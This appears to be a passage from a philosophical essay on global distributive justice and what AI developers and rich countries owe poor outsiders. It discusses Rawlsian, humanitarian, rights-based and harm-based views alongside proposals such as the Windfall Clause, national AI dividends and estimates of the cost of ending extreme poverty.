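A company is harder to classify than an engineer or a tax office because the law creates it and limits its owners' liability, but it chooses its own business. Followers of Rawls have therefore argued about whether companies belong to the basic structure, assuming that principles of justice apply to companies if and only if they do.

In *Corporate Institutions in a Weakened Welfare State*, Blanc and Al-Amoudi (2013) propose that which institutions belong to Rawls's basic structure can change. They take the basic structure to be the institutions that guarantee a fair distribution of what Rawls called primary goods, such as income and opportunities. They argue that the decline of Western welfare states over the past forty years is a reason to count more corporate institutions as part of it. Other readers of Rawls deny that a company can belong to the basic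 structure at all.

Brian Berkey thinks this classification matters less than both sides suppose. In *Rawlsian Institutionalism and Business Ethics* (2020), he argues that because we should care about how companies affect people's economic and social conditions, we should reject the view that justice binds companies only if they are part of the basic structure. If two drug companies could each halve a price at little cost to themselves, but only one belonged to the basic structure, it would be odd to conclude that the other's patients had no complaint.

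A Rawlsian could answer that the classification rests on real differences. An institution belongs to the basic structure because people cannot avoid it and because it sets the terms of their other dealings. But companies have these features to different degrees. A developer whose models ran every bank in B would have them to a high degree, while one that sold a photo editor would hardly have them. It seems better to let a company's duties vary with these features than to look for a boundary.

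One could also doubt whether a company can have duties of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* separates this question from what the company's individual members should do. The developer has a board that can make and carry out decisions, which is enough for most purposes here. Anyone who disagrees can read "the developer should share" as a statement about its directors, owners and staff.

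### Checking, burden and authority

Some defenders of Rawls reply to Cohen that principles of justice must be public, meaning that people can see whether others are following them. Anyone can read a tax law, but nobody can check whether the engineer would have worked for $300,000, and she may not know herself. Cohen answered that people can share a standard without measuring exactly who meets it. In wartime Britain, people expected one another to do their bit, though nobody could say precisely how much that was.

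A listed company's finances are easier to check than an engineer's, since it must publish its accounts. But outsiders still can't tell how much it needs to keep. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has $131 billion on hand and has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. The resident of D could argue that the company can spare some of the $131 billion, and the company could reply that it has none to spare because its commitments are larger.

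The principle of publicity can also create duties for companies. Gabriel argues that people are entitled to understand the institutions that shape their lives, so developers whose systems help run those institutions should test the systems before deployment and explain in plain language how they perform.

Another reply is that duties of justice would be too demanding. This is persuasive for individuals, who have families and only one life to lead. It applies to a company only indirectly, through its staff and the people whose pensions depend on its stock. A developer could argue more persuasively that if it gave away half its revenue, it might fall behind a rival that gave away nothing, and soon have no revenue to share.

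Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer the worry about burdens by comparing the cost of sharing with the good it would do, which could be enormous. They acknowledge that some philosophers think the absolute cost matters too, however much others gain. Either way, competition limits how much a developer can give, but it does not show that the developer can give nothing. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would put 5% of its shares into a fund for public benefit. Canelakes reports that the company sold stock a month later at $83 a share, above its advertised range of $70 to $78. The price might have been higher without the fund, but a gift of this size did not drive investors away.

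The last reply is that companies lack the authority to redistribute. Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that an executive who spends a company's money on social causes is in effect taxing its owners and deciding how to use the proceeds, though nobody elected him to do so. This objection is serious if the owners expected him to pursue profit, but weaker if they knew about the other aims when they bought their shares. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider more than profit. It told investors that it has to balance their financial interests against its public purpose and "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct".

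The developer would have no right to govern D, even with its owners' consent. But it can give people money or cheaper access to its models without having any authority over them. So its lack of authority is a reason for it not to act as a government, but doesn't settle how much of its own gains it should share.

### When states do not act

Onora O'Neill's *Agents of Justice* (2001) distinguishes primary agents of justice from secondary ones. A primary agent, usually a state, can decide how to put principles of justice into practice in its territory and can give other bodies the powers and tasks needed to do so. A secondary agent contributes mainly by doing what the primary agent demands. Where the state works well, a company can do most of what justice requires of it by obeying the law and paying taxes.

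O'Neill argues that the distinction begins to break down in the many states that do not work well. If a country has no working system of labor inspection, a mining company gains little credit for passing inspections. It has to decide for itself whether to ventilate the mine and whether to pay bribes. O'Neill also rejects the assumption that companies can care only about profit. Their duties depend on what they can do, and a large company in a weak state may be able to do a lot.

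Her argument applies well to data workers. If B does not enforce its rules on pay and working hours, the developer can write decent terms into its contracts and check that the firms it hires keep to them. The argument applies less easily to D, where the developer has no business and so fewer ways to act.

A's refusal to share is a different case, because A has the power to tax the developer for D's benefit and has decided not to. The developer would not be overruling A's voters if it shared the money anyway, since by declining to tax the money they left its owners free to spend it as they choose. The objection that the developer is overruling voters is much stronger where the law forbids a particular kind of help. For example, a developer could not justify supplying restricted chips to C by saying that A should have allowed it.

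### Taking up other people's slack

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give the fullest account of what developers owe. They write about "technologists", meaning everyone with the power to make decisions about a technology's design, funding, management or use. The term covers investors and policymakers as well as companies. Gabriel works at a developer, Google DeepMind.

Human rights could give technologists duties to people in need in two ways. On one view, states have these duties first, and when states fail, the duties pass to whoever is most able to help. On the other, everyone has them from the start, but they are "imperfect" duties, which people must fulfill in some way of their own choosing. On both views, the capacity to help matters a great deal. Technologists should do their fair share and, if others are plainly failing to do theirs, may have to do some of what those others have left undone.

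Suppose it would cost $10 billion a year to meet everyone's basic needs in D, and ten developers could each pay $1 billion. If seven refuse, the other three could still pay $1 billion each, or they could cover the whole cost by paying about $3.3 billion each. Murphy argued in later work that nobody has to do more because others do less, so on his view the three may stop at $1 billion. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite him on fair shares but think the duty can grow.

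Whether the three developers must take up the slack left by the other seven probably depends on what people in D lack. If one of two nurses on a ward goes home early, the other should answer all the patients' emergency bells, but she doesn't have to do all her colleague's paperwork. Similarly, the three developers may have to cover the others' part of the cost while people in D lack medicine. If everyone there has enough and complains only that others have far more, it is much less clear that the three should cover what the other seven refuse to pay. A duty to take up slack therefore supports humanitarian claims more strongly than claims to a comparative share.

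Another difficulty is that an imperfect duty lets the developer choose whom to help. The developer may choose the resident of D, but she has no claim on the money. If it gives generously to people in B instead, she cannot say that it has failed in its duty, even if she is poorer than they are.

Recent grants show how such choices can turn out. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". In October 2026, it announced $50 million for 163 nonprofits, all of them in 35 American states and Washington, D.C., according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026). Canelakes reports that Anthropic pledged the same amount in November for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, and that the first recipients included a food bank and a firefighters' toy program.

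These are small parts of what the two organizations could give, and other parts may help people farther away. The OpenAI Foundation also pays for medical research, and a cure could help people anywhere. Helping a food bank in San Francisco isn't wrong, but the resident of D is poorer than most of the people these grants will help. On the account of imperfect duties, she has no complaint that the grants go to them instead of her.

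Gabriel and Kasirzadeh could limit the developer's discretion. Their own argument from fairness gives more weight to people with worse prospects, so a developer that ignored the poorest would need a good explanation. The developer could also hand the choice to someone else, for example by paying into a fund that outsiders help to run. Either change would bring the duty closer to a claim that the resident of D could make in her own name.

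### What developers have promised

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains one of the broadest promises. The company committed itself to using its influence over artificial general intelligence for the benefit of all, and wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must put another person's interests before their own.

OpenAI reorganized its business in October 2025 and left the foundation in control. At the end of that year, the foundation held OpenAI shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It made about $41 million in grants in 2025, or one dollar for every $4,000 it held. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that the foundation approved $1 billion in grants in the most recent eight months of 2026 and has already paid out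 several hundred million. The approved grants are still less than 1% of its holdings, though a foundation cannot sell that much stock quickly.

The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that Anthropic's founders expected AI to become immensely powerful and saw that outside laws and norms did not yet constrain the companies developing it. So they tried to build a legal structure into Anthropic's ownership that would hold the company to safety and responsibility while still letting investors profit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as an independent body of five people with no financial stake, who would gradually gain the power to choose most of the board.

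The trust now shares power with the founders. Its special shares carry the right to elect a majority of directors but no right to profits. Anthropic says the seven founders own a company that holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. None of these arrangements gives a vote to the resident of D, or to anyone else simply because the company's mission is to benefit them.

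The founders have also each pledged to give away 80% of their stock, a total of $112 billion at the price of the November share sale. But in the filing, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of what the founders intend, and they have not decided when to give or to whom. They could also keep their pledges without giving up much power, because a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still help decide how the controlling share votes (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*).

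The company's own fund is a firmer commitment, because Anthropic has already transferred the 5% of its shares. Canelakes puts their value at about $74 billion in late November. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic says its board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. The fund might give to charities or pay "specific populations" directly. But Anthropic owns the fund outright and has not said when payments will start or which populations it has in mind.

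### Whether a mission creates a duty

A promise normally creates a duty to the person who receives it. If a man promises his dying brother to look after his baby niece and then neglects her, he wrongs his brother. It is less clear that he breaks a promise to the niece, who never heard it. She would have a stronger complaint based on the promise if she learned of it as an adult and turned down a scholarship because she was counting on her uncle's help.

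Most outsiders, like the baby, have not relied on the developers' missions. The resident of D may never have heard of OpenAI's charter, and she has given up nothing because of it. But donors gave money to OpenAI when it was only a nonprofit, and some engineers took jobs at Anthropic because of its stated mission. If either company abandoned its mission, these people could say that it had misled them.

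Under Delaware law, the directors of a public benefit corporation owe no duty to a person merely because the corporation's stated purpose would benefit her, and only shareholders with large enough stakes may sue over how the directors balance their aims. A charity such as the OpenAI Foundation must use its assets for its charitable purposes, and a state's attorney general can take it to court if it doesn't, so its mission is more binding than a founder's pledge. But the attorney general is an official of the developer's own country, and the resident of D cannot bring the case herself.

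The missions are also vague about amounts. A developer whose models led to better medicines and a free chatbot could truthfully say that it had benefited humanity, even if its owners kept nearly all of the money. "Benefits all of humanity" requires something for everyone, including the resident of D, but sets no minimum and no standard for how her share should compare with anyone else's.

We can tell whether a developer's duty is one of justice or of promise-keeping by asking whether it would still have the duty if it had never made the promise. If it owes outsiders a share because of unfair world trade or the accident of birth, it would owe just as much with an ordinary profit-making charter, and so would a rival with no public mission. If the duty comes only from the promise, the rival owes nothing, and developers have a reason to promise less.

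A promise could still help someone who already has a claim of justice, because it can settle whom to help when a duty leaves that open. If the developer announced that it would pay 5% of its profits to the government of D every year, the resident of D would know what to expect and could complain if the payments stopped. The amount would also rise with the developer's success, which a duty to relieve need would not require. The shares in Anthropic's fund likewise rise and fall in value with the company, but nobody outside the company can yet say that any of the money is for them.

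Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a January 2026 essay that people who become rich from AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic effects. If he is right, the founders had that responsibility before they pledged anything and would still have it if they withdrew their pledges. But it may not be a responsibility to outsiders. Sataua quotes Amodei's fear of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", and the founders could try to prevent that by giving all the money away in the United States.

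## What is owed if distributive justice stops at the border

Suppose the founders did give all the money away in the United States, and Blake, Nagel and Freeman are right that the resident of D has no claim to a comparative share of it. She might still have good reason to complain. People who think distributive justice applies only within borders usually accept several other duties to outsiders, though these duties end at different points.

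### Nagel's minimum

Nagel thinks all people have humanitarian duties to one another. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh quote his description of the "minimal concern we owe to fellow human beings threatened with starvation", which he also extends to people facing early death from easily preventable disease. He expects anyone who isn't an egoist to accept this duty. Humanitarian duties like this one end once people's basic needs are met.

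In *Poverty and Food: Why Charity is Not Enough*, Nagel (1977) puts inequalities that leave people starving "in a different moral class" from those higher up the scale, such as luxury for some people and marginal poverty for others. So A's most urgent duty could end once the resident of D had enough to eat, even if she still could not afford to keep her daughter in school.

Lowry (2008) explains in *Global Justice and Two Kinds of Liberalism* that, on Nagel's view, citizens have no obligation to extend their special duties to people abroad. Nagel expected global justice to arrive, if it ever did, through "patently unjust and illegitimate global structures of power" that people could later take over for more democratic purposes. Meanwhile, the resident of D can demand food and medicine from A, but she cannot demand that A help create the institutions that would give her a larger claim.

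### Rawls's duty of assistance

Rawls's duty to assist burdened societies is mainly about institutions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, burdened societies lack the political traditions, the know-how and often the resources to govern themselves decently. Not every poor country is burdened in this sense, and a country with a lot of oil can be. Rawls doubted that money would be the main form of help, since advice and training might do more.

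If D's government had collapsed, A would have to help rebuild it, and could do so partly by supplying AI models that helped judges clear a backlog of cases. But if D's courts and ministries work well, the duty of assistance has ended, even if D's people earn $3,000 a year and no matter how much the developer earns.

Rawls had two other reasons to limit poverty or inequality. He thought every society must respect human rights, which guarantee each person a minimum of material prosperity and physical security. He also objected to inequalities between peoples that had unjust effects on their relations, as when one country is so much richer than another that it no longer treats it as an equal in treaty talks. That objection has no fixed cut-off, and it could matter more in a world with very unequal access to AI than it did when he wrote.

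### The right to share in science

In *Poverty and rights*, Nickel argues that severe poverty violates economic and social rights, including those to basic health care and basic education, and that many parties therefore have high-priority duties to work towards ending it. If he is right, the resident of D can appeal to these duties rather than to anyone's generosity.

Article 27 of the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits", which seems to fit AI especially well. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh recount that Latin American delegates championed this clause because they thought poor countries could not develop without access to science. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) put a similar right into a treaty. The United States, where the largest AI developers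 are based, has signed the covenant but never ratified it.

On a plain reading, this right does not end when people have enough to eat. But sharing in a benefit only means receiving some of it, and neither article sets an amount. Both also protect the interests of authors and inventors, so a developer does not violate the right merely by patenting a drug. The resident of D could object if she got nothing from AI, but she would find it harder to show that she was getting too little.

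Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's narrower argument covers only basic needs. It is strongest where a technology is the only way to meet them. In an epidemic, for example, people's need for a drug can override its owner's right to withhold it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that AI is rarely indispensable in this way yet, though they think it could help to predict extreme weather. They also argue that a technology need not be the only means of meeting a need, since it may be the best practical one. Mobile phones, for example, improved incomes, health and schooling in poor countries without many of the difficulties of foreign aid.

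They accept that the level at which these claims end can rise, because what a person needs for a minimally decent life depends partly on the technology of the time. Nobody in 1900 had a right to a polio vaccine, because there wasn't one, but a child has a strong claim to it now. If AI made accurate diagnosis cheap and routine, a clinic in D without it might fall below the minimum, even if its care was no worse than before.

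### Beneficence

Beneficence is the duty to do good for others, whether or not they have a right to it. The philosopher Peter Singer gave the best-known argument for a demanding version of this duty in a 1971 essay. He argued that someone who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in, even if it ruins her clothes. He concluded that we must prevent bad things when we can do so "without thereby sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance", as Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer* sets out. By this principle, an engineer at an AI developer who earns $1 million should give away most of it, because she could do so without losing anything as important as a child's life.

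Many people find this too demanding, so Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also use a weaker principle, that if we can do something extraordinarily good while sacrificing little ourselves, we should. This would plainly require the developer to let hospitals in D use a diagnostic model that cost it almost nothing to run, but it would be much less likely to require the developer to hand over half its stock.

Singer's principle can require a very large sacrifice, but only while there is something bad to prevent. The weaker principle could require A to make people in D much better off even if nobody there was in need, but only up to the point where the sacrifice becomes serious. Beneficence also may not give the resident of D a claim of her own, because a person can fail to do enough good without wronging anyone in particular.

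### Harm and exploitation

Pogge later made an argument that doesn't depend on beneficence or a worldwide difference principle. Nearly everyone accepts a duty not to harm others, and he argues that rich countries violate it on an enormous scale by imposing economic rules that keep people poor. One of these rules lets whoever controls a country sell its natural resources and borrow in its name. A general who seizes power can legally sell copper to a company that supplies data centers and use the proceeds to stay in power, so the rule rewards people for seizing power. The philosopher Leif Wenar holds that a country's resources belong to its people, so a ruler who sells them without the people's consent is stealing them.

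Here too, whether rules harm someone depends on what we compare the present with, and Pogge's critics dispute his comparison. Risse compares the present with a world where rich and poor never dealt with one another. Most people in history were very poor, so these dealings may have made the poor better off. Alan Patten objects that Pogge compares the present with what the poor would have in a just world, and that failing to create a just world is not the same as causing poverty. Joshua Cohen points out that geography and domestic politics also affect how rich a country is.

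Pogge replies that we should compare the current rules with workable alternatives under which far fewer people would be deprived of their human rights. This is a reasonable answer for a particular rule. We can describe a world in which a general could not legally sell the copper, and Pogge doesn't have to show that the change would end poverty. His reply is less convincing for the world economy as a whole, because nobody can say how much poverty would remain under the best alternative. His argument therefore supports reforming specific rules more clearly than it supports paying any specific sum. It would also no longer apply once the rules left everyone's human rights secure, even if the rich stayed much richer.

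A past wrong could create a separate debt. If A once ruled D and left behind institutions designed to extract its wealth, A may owe repair to D. But a poorer country that A had never ruled would not have this claim.

Lowry's argument about exploitation does not depend on a history of this kind. Nagel treats agreements between states as voluntary contracts because no higher authority imposes them. Lowry answers that a powerful party can enforce unequal terms "from the side", through its ability to damage the other's interests. Suppose D's hospitals depend on the developer's model, and A says it will allow continued access only if its companies get mining rights at half their value. D signs because people would die if it lost the model. A has not carried out its threat, but D would not have accepted those terms without it. D can demand a fair price for the mining rights, but it would need a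 further argument to demand a share of everything the developer earns.

### More than relief and less than equality

Cohen and Sabel (2006), in *Extra rempublicam nulla justitia?* ("No justice outside the state?"), think Nagel was wrong to recognize no duties between relieving need and securing equality. They distinguish Nagel's strong statism, on which every duty beyond humanitarian aid depends on a state, from a weaker form, on which only the duty to secure equality does.

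Cohen and Sabel's main example is the WTO. They argue that it in effect makes rules for the people of its member countries, since poor countries cannot realistically stay out. They think such bodies have a duty of "inclusion". Roughly, rule-makers must give some weight to the interests of everyone affected, though not necessarily the equal weight that a state owes its citizens.

For example, suppose an international AI authority has to choose between three equally safe licensing schemes, and everyone already has enough. A and D have the same population. The first scheme brings A a gain of 100 and D a gain of 1, the second brings them 97 and 12, and the third brings them 50 each. Humanitarian duty gives the authority no reason to prefer any of these. Inclusion rules out the first scheme, because it gives A only 3 more than the second does and D 11 less, but it does not require the third.

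If a fourth scheme offered 80 and 20, it would be hard to say whether inclusion required the authority to choose it. A critic could also reply that an international body that treats a weak country badly should just stop, and that no principle about shares is needed to see this. That is true of many abuses, but the licensing authority isn't harming D under any of these schemes. It has to divide the benefits, and a duty not to harm gives it little guidance on how to do so.

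The demands of inclusion may also have a practical limit. Lowry suggests that if states are free to refuse new ties, they may also be free to leave existing ones, as long as they compensate the others reasonably. A state could then leave if an authority asked too much of it.

### The cost of ending extreme poverty

As long as many people are still very poor, most of these duties require similar action. Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues (2025) used household surveys from 23 countries to estimate that ending extreme poverty by giving people money would cost about 0.3% of the world economy each year. A later version of the study, *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026), covers 34 countries, which are home to 76% of the world's extremely poor people.

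The main difficulty is identifying who is poor. A survey may record what a few thousand families consume, but no government knows this about everyone. But officials can check things that tend to go with poverty, such as what a house is made of. The researchers trained statistical models to predict from such facts how poor a family was likely to be. They then calculated how much to pay each kind of family so that a given budget would most reduce the gap between poor people's consumption and the poverty line. This line was $2.15 a day, adjusted for price differences between countries.

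Reducing the poverty rate to 1% in all 34 countries would cost $211 billion a year. If officials knew every family's exact living standard, they could close as much of the poverty gap for about a quarter of that. Paying everyone a basic income equal to the poverty line would cost about five times the $211 billion. Reducing poverty to 1% worldwide would cost an estimated $304 billion a year, or 0.28% of global output. That is more than the $223 billion in aid that rich donor countries gave in 2023, but only an eighth of what the world spends on alcohol.

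The estimate depends on several assumptions. The money would have to be added to existing aid every year. The average country in the sample would have to receive payments equal to 16% of its national income, which could push up its exchange rate. Administration would cost extra, though probably not much compared with the payments. Using the World Bank's newer poverty line of $3 a day raises the cost in the 34 countries by 64%. If the cost rose as much elsewhere, the world total would be about $500 billion.

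Basic rights cover more than income. *Shortfall of domestic resources to eradicate extreme poverty by 2030* (2024) cites estimates that poorer countries need another $400 billion to $700 billion a year to meet the UN's wider development goals.

AI companies could not pay for this program, which would cost $304 billion a year, out of present profits. Anthropic's annual adjusted operating profit, at its third-quarter rate, would cover less than ten days of it. If OpenAI and Anthropic had no costs, their combined revenue would cover about half. By contrast, the roughly $800 billion that Anthropic has committed to spending on computing power would pay for more than two and a half years. Paying for the program permanently from a fund that earned 4% a year would take $7.6 trillion, about five times what Anthropic was worth in November.

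Rich countries could pay to end extreme poverty now, at a cost of about 0.47% of the combined output of the OECD's mostly rich members. In a survey in early 2026, 73.5% of respondents in nine OECD countries said they would support giving 0.5% of national output to poor countries, though people may be more generous in a survey than when they have to pay the tax. So a duty to end extreme poverty doesn't depend on AI becoming more profitable, and it falls on many people who have nothing to do with AI.

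Nagel, Singer, Nickel and Pogge could all support transfers on this scale, as could anyone who wants equality. Rawls would probably want to spend more of the money on improving governments. The clearest opponents are libertarians such as Bas van der Vossen and Jason Brennan, who argue that economic freedom does more for poor people than attempts to reduce inequality.

### A rich and unequal world

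Suppose AI has made everyone rich by present standards. People in D each have $60,000 a year, good schools and an honest government, and they live to about 85. In A, the average income is $6 million, and treatments that the developer discovered keep people healthy until 130. Residents of D have far more than any numerical floor would guarantee, and A has not robbed or cheated anyone.

If the difference were only one of income, Nagel and Rawls would not consider it unjust. A strict consequentialist, who thinks we must always bring about the best outcome we can, would still want transfers. The poverty researchers also measured welfare by the logarithm of consumption, so a 10% increase is worth the same to anyone, rich or poor. On that measure, moving $6,000 from someone in A to someone in D does about 95 times as much good as harm, before counting any effect on incentives. Singer's principle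 probably wouldn't require the transfer, because living on $60,000 a year is not a bad thing that needs to be prevented. The weaker principle probably wouldn't require it either, because a 10% raise for a comfortable person is hardly an extraordinary good.

Blake gives an example, much like Nozick's islands, in which such a gap does not seem unjust. The lost island of Atlantis rises into a completely just world, and each Atlantean owns a few diamonds and is richer than the average person elsewhere. It seems odd that their arrival alone should make the world unjust. But D, unlike Atlantis, already shares patent and trade rules with A, so Cohen and Sabel could ask for more than Blake would, though still less than equality.

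The difference in lifespan is harder to accept. Suppose the treatment costs $1,000 per person to make, and the developer charges $500,000, more than eight years' income in D. Making enough for all 10 million people there would cost $10 billion and give each of them up to 45 more years of life. Because the benefit would be very great and the cost to A small, even the weaker principle of beneficence would require A to provide the treatment. The right to share in science would support the same conclusion. If the treatment cost $5 million per person to make, the total would be $50 trillion, and the weaker principle would no longer require A to provide it.

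Nagel's view is less clear here, because it depends on whether death at 85 is "early." It is not early by the standards of any society up to now, but a doctor in this future could easily prevent it. If Nagel's threshold rises with what medicine can do, his humanitarian duty could cover the treatment too. It would still not be a duty of equality, because the resident of D would have the same claim even if nobody in A had used the treatment yet.

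She would have a further complaint if a patent treaty stopped chemists in D from making the treatment themselves. A would then be declining to save people in D and also preventing them from saving themselves. As with other patents, the need to pay for research would justify a price only as high as the research required.

Inequality of power could wrong outsiders no matter how rich they were. Republican philosophers such as Philip Pettit think that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. Suppose the developer's models run D's banks and power grid. A has never threatened to switch the models off, but D's ministers find out what A wants before they vote on any treaty. On the republican view, A dominates D even though everyone in D lives well. Many republicans think distributive justice belongs mainly within states, but they still want international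 institutions to prevent this kind of domination. Rawls could also object, because D would no longer be negotiating as an equal.

A guaranteed supply or a copy of the models would usually be enough, as with the hospital that relied on a restricted Chinese model, and might cost A very little. But if A was so far ahead that no court or treaty could hold it to its promises, the only reliable protection might be to shrink its lead, perhaps by giving D its own chips and a share in the developer. In that case, even someone who saw nothing wrong with unequal wealth could have good reason to support a large transfer.

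Status gives outsiders a weaker case. Elizabeth Anderson and others think equality matters mostly within relationships, where it stops some people from dominating or marginalizing others. A scientist in D might find that journals ignored her because she could not afford the models her colleagues in A were using. She could reasonably complain of being shut out of a profession she shares with them, and the remedy would be access to the models. If people in D merely felt inferior when they saw how people in A lived, it would be hard to say who had wronged them, unless A also treated them as inferiors, for example by humiliating them at its border.

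Differences in income would matter more where both groups wanted something that AI could not make more of. A house by the sea in D might cost $500,000, which is a month's income for the average person in A. If enough people from A bought one, local families could no longer afford to live there, even though their incomes had not fallen. D could limit sales to foreigners. If A's trade terms forbade such limits, the resident of D could ask A to drop that condition, and people in A would give up only some of their holiday homes.

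## What each view implies for actual sharing plans

Governments, companies and researchers have proposed many ways to share the gains from AI, mostly without deciding which theory of justice is right. To judge a plan by these theories, we need to know who would pay, who would receive the money or services, and whether anyone has put the plan into practice.

### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits. What a company owes depends on its profits as a share of world output, and the rates rise in bands, like those of an income tax. In their illustrative version, a company pays:

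- nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output;
- 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output;
- 20% of profits between 1% and 10%;
- 50% of anything above 10%.

If the developer's profits equal 2% of world output, it owes 0.009% of world output on the part between 0.1% and 1%, and 0.2% of world output on the part between 1% and 2%. The total is 0.209% of world output, or about 10.5% of its profits. With world output at roughly $110 trillion, the developer would make $2.2 trillion a year and pay about $230 billion, which is three quarters of the estimated cost of nearly ending extreme poverty.

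Anthropic would owe nothing today, because its adjusted operating profit would have to grow about fifteenfold to reach the lowest band that requires a payment. The total owed would also be much smaller if profits were split between companies. If two developers each made profits of 1% of world output, together they would owe 0.018% of world output, less than a tenth of what a single company with the same total profit would owe.

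O'Keefe and colleagues wanted companies to sign early, while a windfall was still unlikely and the promise was cheap. For a company with a 1% chance of making $5 trillion a year by 2060, they put the expected cost of the promise at about $650 million in 2019, some 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. They argued that American courts would judge the promise by its cost when the company made it, as they do with stock options that later become worth billions. With a 10% chance of the same profits, the cost would be $6.5 billion. So a leading developer would find the promise harder to justify to shareholders now than in 2019.

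The clause is still a proposal, although Anthropic's fund for public benefit resembles it in some ways. The clause leaves open who would receive the money. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted the spending to benefit humanity broadly, with particular attention to harm caused by AI. Whoever spent the money could therefore put a programmer in A who had lost her job to AI ahead of the resident of D, who never had one.

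### The Windfall Trust

As originally designed, the Windfall Trust would have decided who received the money. According to Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, the trust's assets would belong to all of humanity, and it would pay a basic income to the poorest people first, so that the lowest income in the world rose steadily. This order of payment is close to the rule in the earlier tax example, which always gave the next unit to whoever had least.

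The nonprofit now does other work, which IACC's *Adrian Brown*, a profile of its founder and chief executive, describes as helping governments, institutions and communities prepare for the economic effects of advanced AI. That work may lead to better policy, but the worldwide basic income is still only an idea.

### National funds and dividends

A national plan is simpler because one government can carry it out. That government taxes the developer or takes some of its stock. It then pays each citizen a dividend, as Alaska does from its state fund, or spends the returns on public services, as Norway does with its oil money.

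Several people have proposed versions of this for AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wants an American sovereign wealth fund, meaning a state-owned investment fund. Fortune's *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026) reports that 70% of Americans support forcing AI companies to share stock with such a fund. *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout* (Cannon, 2026) proposes giving American adults their own technology shares. In Britain, *A Piece of the Machine* (2026), by the member of parliament Liam Byrne, calls for a National AI Dividend Fund.

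OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April 2026. The blogger Nicolle Weeks replied that taxation already gives governments a good way to redistribute AI wealth. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit. A government that owned part of them would have a reason to protect them from all three.

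These plans share the gains within one country, although much of the money comes from abroad. Norway sells oil from its own seabed, but the developer in A sells to customers around the world and relies on the work of people in many countries. If A pays its citizens a dividend from the developer's profits, a hospital in B that buys access to the model helps pay for it.

### When AI could pay for a dividend

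*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2026) estimates how productive AI would have to become before the United States could pay every adult $12,000 a year out of the gains. These payments would cost 11% of American output, or about $3.2 trillion a year.

In Nayebi's model, AI can do a fixed 42% of the tasks in the economy, and it becomes more productive at those tasks without taking on new ones. The productivity it needs, as a multiple of today's automation, is

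*γ* = *k* × [*b* / (*Θ*(1 − *c*))]⁰·⁶⁶

Here *b* is the cost of the dividend as a share of output, *Θ* is the share of AI income that the public captures through taxes or ownership, and *c* is the share that goes to running costs such as computing and safety. The constant *k* covers everything else, including how many tasks AI can do.

The public now captures about 14.5%, judging by the effective federal corporate tax rate, and Nayebi assumes running costs of 60%. On those figures, AI would have to be about 5.6 times as productive as today's automation. If the public captured a third, 3.2 times would be enough. By the same formula, capturing everything would lower the multiple only to about 1.6, so most of the reduction comes well before full nationalization. A dividend of 5% of output would need a multiple of 3.3 at today's rate of capture, or 1.9 if the public captured a third.

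Nayebi does not offer these figures as a forecast. Running costs are very uncertain, and the main estimate ranges from 4.8 to 7.6 across plausible values for them. Nayebi also cautions that being able to tax an AI company does not give a country the "sole moral entitlement" to value that people produce around the world.

Rich countries could pay to end extreme poverty with about 0.47% of their output. If the United States added that to an 11% dividend, the multiple required by the formula would rise from 5.6 to about 5.8. So if AI ever made the dividend affordable, the United States would save very little by leaving out the world's poorest people. But dividing $3.2 trillion equally among everyone alive would give each person about $390, and few Americans would vote to exchange $12,000 for that.

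Nayebi also finds that competition makes a dividend harder to pay for, because it reduces the profits a government can tax. This could put the citizen of A at odds with people abroad. If A opened the market to new developers, the hospital in B would pay less, but A's fund would have less to distribute.

Countries without developers can tax what developers sell to them. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes*, propose taxing the use of AI models at the point of sale. This might raise a useful amount in B, but very little in a poor country where few people use AI. If 70,000 of D's 10 million people paid $20 a month for a model, a 10% tax would raise about $1.7 million a year, or 17 cents per person.

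### International funds and access to models

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three things that countries with leading AI companies could share: the means of developing AI, such as chips, data and training for engineers; access to finished models; and some of the money made from AI.

The UN's plans mostly concern the means of development. A UN advisory body recommended a Global Fund on AI in 2024. Secretary-General António Guterres followed in July 2025 with a report on voluntary ways to pay for AI capacity in poorer countries. According to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*, the aim is for every country to reach a "minimum irreducible AI capacity".

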